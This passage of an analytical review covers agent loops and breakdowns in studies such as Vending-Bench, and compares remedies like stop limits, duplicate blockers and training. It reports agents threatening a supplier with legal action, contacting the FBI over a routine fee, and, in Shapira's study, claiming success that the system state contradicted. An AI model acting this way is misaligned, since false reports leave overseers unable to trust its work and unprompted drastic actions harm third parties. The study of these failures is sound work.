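*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested agents on a mechanical puzzle box with four moving parts, some of which block others. Agents chose one part to move at a time, saw the result, and had 20 moves to open the box. In the physical version, OpenAI's o1 controlled a robot arm. It reached its final success rate of 80% sooner with ordinary camera images, which it often misread, than with an exact description of every part.

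Zenkri and Brock then simulated the puzzle with GPT-4o in 210 trials and sometimes told the model the opposite of what a move had done. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials when the reports were accurate and about 66% when 40% of them were false. The share of trials with an action loop fell by about 26% from around 80%. Zenkri and Brock suggest that false reports interrupt a cycle in which a failed move leaves the box unchanged and the model tries the same moves again.

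The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that success improved. Their definition of a loop is very broad and covers any sequence of three or more moves that appears at least twice in a trial. An agent that chose among four parts at random for all 20 moves would produce a loop in roughly three-quarters of trials. Successful trials also end early, which leaves less time for a sequence to recur, so success could have reduced the loop count. The authors also note that both models are out of date and that they tested only one puzzle.

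### From meltdowns to full-year runs

Business simulations test much longer runs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents manage a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. Every model went off course in some runs. This usually began when an agent tried to stock goods on the morning they were due, before they had arrived. The attempt failed, and the agent pursued an imaginary problem when it only had to wait for the delivery.

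The models then failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared its business closed, reported the continuing fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and eventually sent empty messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action in emails whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in words instead of using the required format. Because one mistake led to several endings, the pattern is more like separate basins than a single attractor.

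The harness helped sustain some of these states. Whenever a model didn't use a tool, the harness sent the same reminder to continue its mission. Sonnet had announced that it was finished but had no way to leave. The states weren't always permanent. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up by message 245 and later began to narrate its despair as a story. Around message 1,081 it noticed the date on a delivery email, then restocked the machine and made some sales.

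Backlund and Petersson doubt that these breakdowns happened because the models' memory filled up. Across nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day the 30,000-token memory became full, and GPT-4o mini did better with a smaller memory. These findings seem to conflict with the DeLoop results, but an agent's history, like a chat's, can both help and harm.

Such meltdowns are no longer typical of the best agents. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version in which suppliers may try to cheat, a run covers a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. On the leaderboard as of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The top models used their tools at a steady rate all year. If an agent had even a 0.1% chance per message of entering a loop it could never leave, it would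 get through 3,000 messages without entering one only 5% of the time. So the best agents must enter such loops much less often than that, or find their way out. The harness may explain part of the improvement, since the new version also has better tools for notes and reminders.

Agents could still do much better on Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. But a low balance doesn't show that an agent looped. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with several vending sites, says more generally that final results explain little about why agents succeed or fail.

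The same caution applies to agents running businesses with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours, and together they earned nothing. Almost all spent most of the time asleep, one for more than 40 hours in a row. This may be a waiting loop like the one GPT-4o mini fell into when Backlund and Petersson removed its daily fee, or it may be a reasonable choice when there is nothing to do until someone replies.

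The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has agents invent and run their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. Three days is a short time to make a new business profitable, and neither the losses nor the sales figures show whether any agent was stuck.

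Software tasks give a better idea of what current agents can finish. In the November 2026 results in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 spent 70.7 hours on 30 tasks, or about 2.4 hours on each. It solved 40% of them, and its average attempt was 80.9% complete. If solved tasks count as 100%, the unsuccessful attempts were about two-thirds complete on average. An agent that often got trapped early would have done much worse.

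### Preventing loops and getting out of them

A remedy can make a loop harder to enter, make it easier to leave, or just end the run. Chen and colleagues compared many remedies on Qwen3-8B under compression, and the table shows some of them.

| Remedy | What it changes | Looping runs | Task success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Look up old steps in a searchable memory | entry | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |
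| Add a list of past actions to the summary | entry | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Temperature 0.7 | entry and escape | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Remind the model when it is stuck | escape | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when the model is stuck | length of run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Block repeated calls | execution of repeats | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| DeLoop training | mainly entry | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

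Most of the remedies had a single run of 300 tasks, so differences of three or four percentage points in success rate could be chance. The loop rate is also a poor measure of whether an agent escapes a loop. A reminder that freed the agent after its first few repeats would not lower the rate, because the run would already count as looping. The number of steps and the success rate are better measures for such remedies, and the reminder improved neither by much.

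**Stop limits** are necessary because no other remedy guarantees that a run will end. They limit the time and money a loop can use, but they don't help the model leave it. Ending stuck runs saved about two steps per task but lowered success by 3.4 points, perhaps because some would have recovered. A limit on total spending or time is safer than one that stops the agent at the first sign of repetition, as long as it covers the outermost loop.

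**Duplicate blockers** stop a repeated tool call from running and return the earlier result with a warning. With the blocker on, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it, and used as many tokens. A blocker is still useful for preventing a second email or payment. It needs exceptions, because repeating a check is sensible when the answer may have changed.

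Better summaries should prevent loops only if the model uses the record of past work they preserve. A list of past actions didn't help. The searchable memory did better, but it still left more loops than the full history.

A **fresh context** can help a stuck agent escape by removing the repeated text and mistaken beliefs that keep it stuck. It also removes the record of what the agent has done, and without that record Qwen3-8B repeated its last call about half the time. A fresh context should therefore include a short list of completed steps, taken from the harness's log rather than the agent's own account.

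**Outside checks** matter because an agent's account can be wrong. Several agents in Shapira and colleagues' study reported success when the state of their systems contradicted that. In Vending-Bench, a program that compared each delivery with the actual stock could have prevented many of the meltdowns. A check helps an agent escape a loop only if it supplies new information, and a test that keeps returning the same error message becomes part of the loop.

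**Temperature** is less useful for agents than for plain text, where sampling prevents most verbatim loops. For agents, a temperature of 0.7 slightly increased looping. Tool calls are short and standard, so a model may make the same call even when it words its reasoning differently. Success still rose by about four points, another sign that loops and failures don't always go together.

Training had by far the largest effect on the model's own behavior. It also works well with a blocker. With both, Qwen3-8B ran a repeated call in 1.3% of tasks and solved 27.7%, although that figure comes from a single run.
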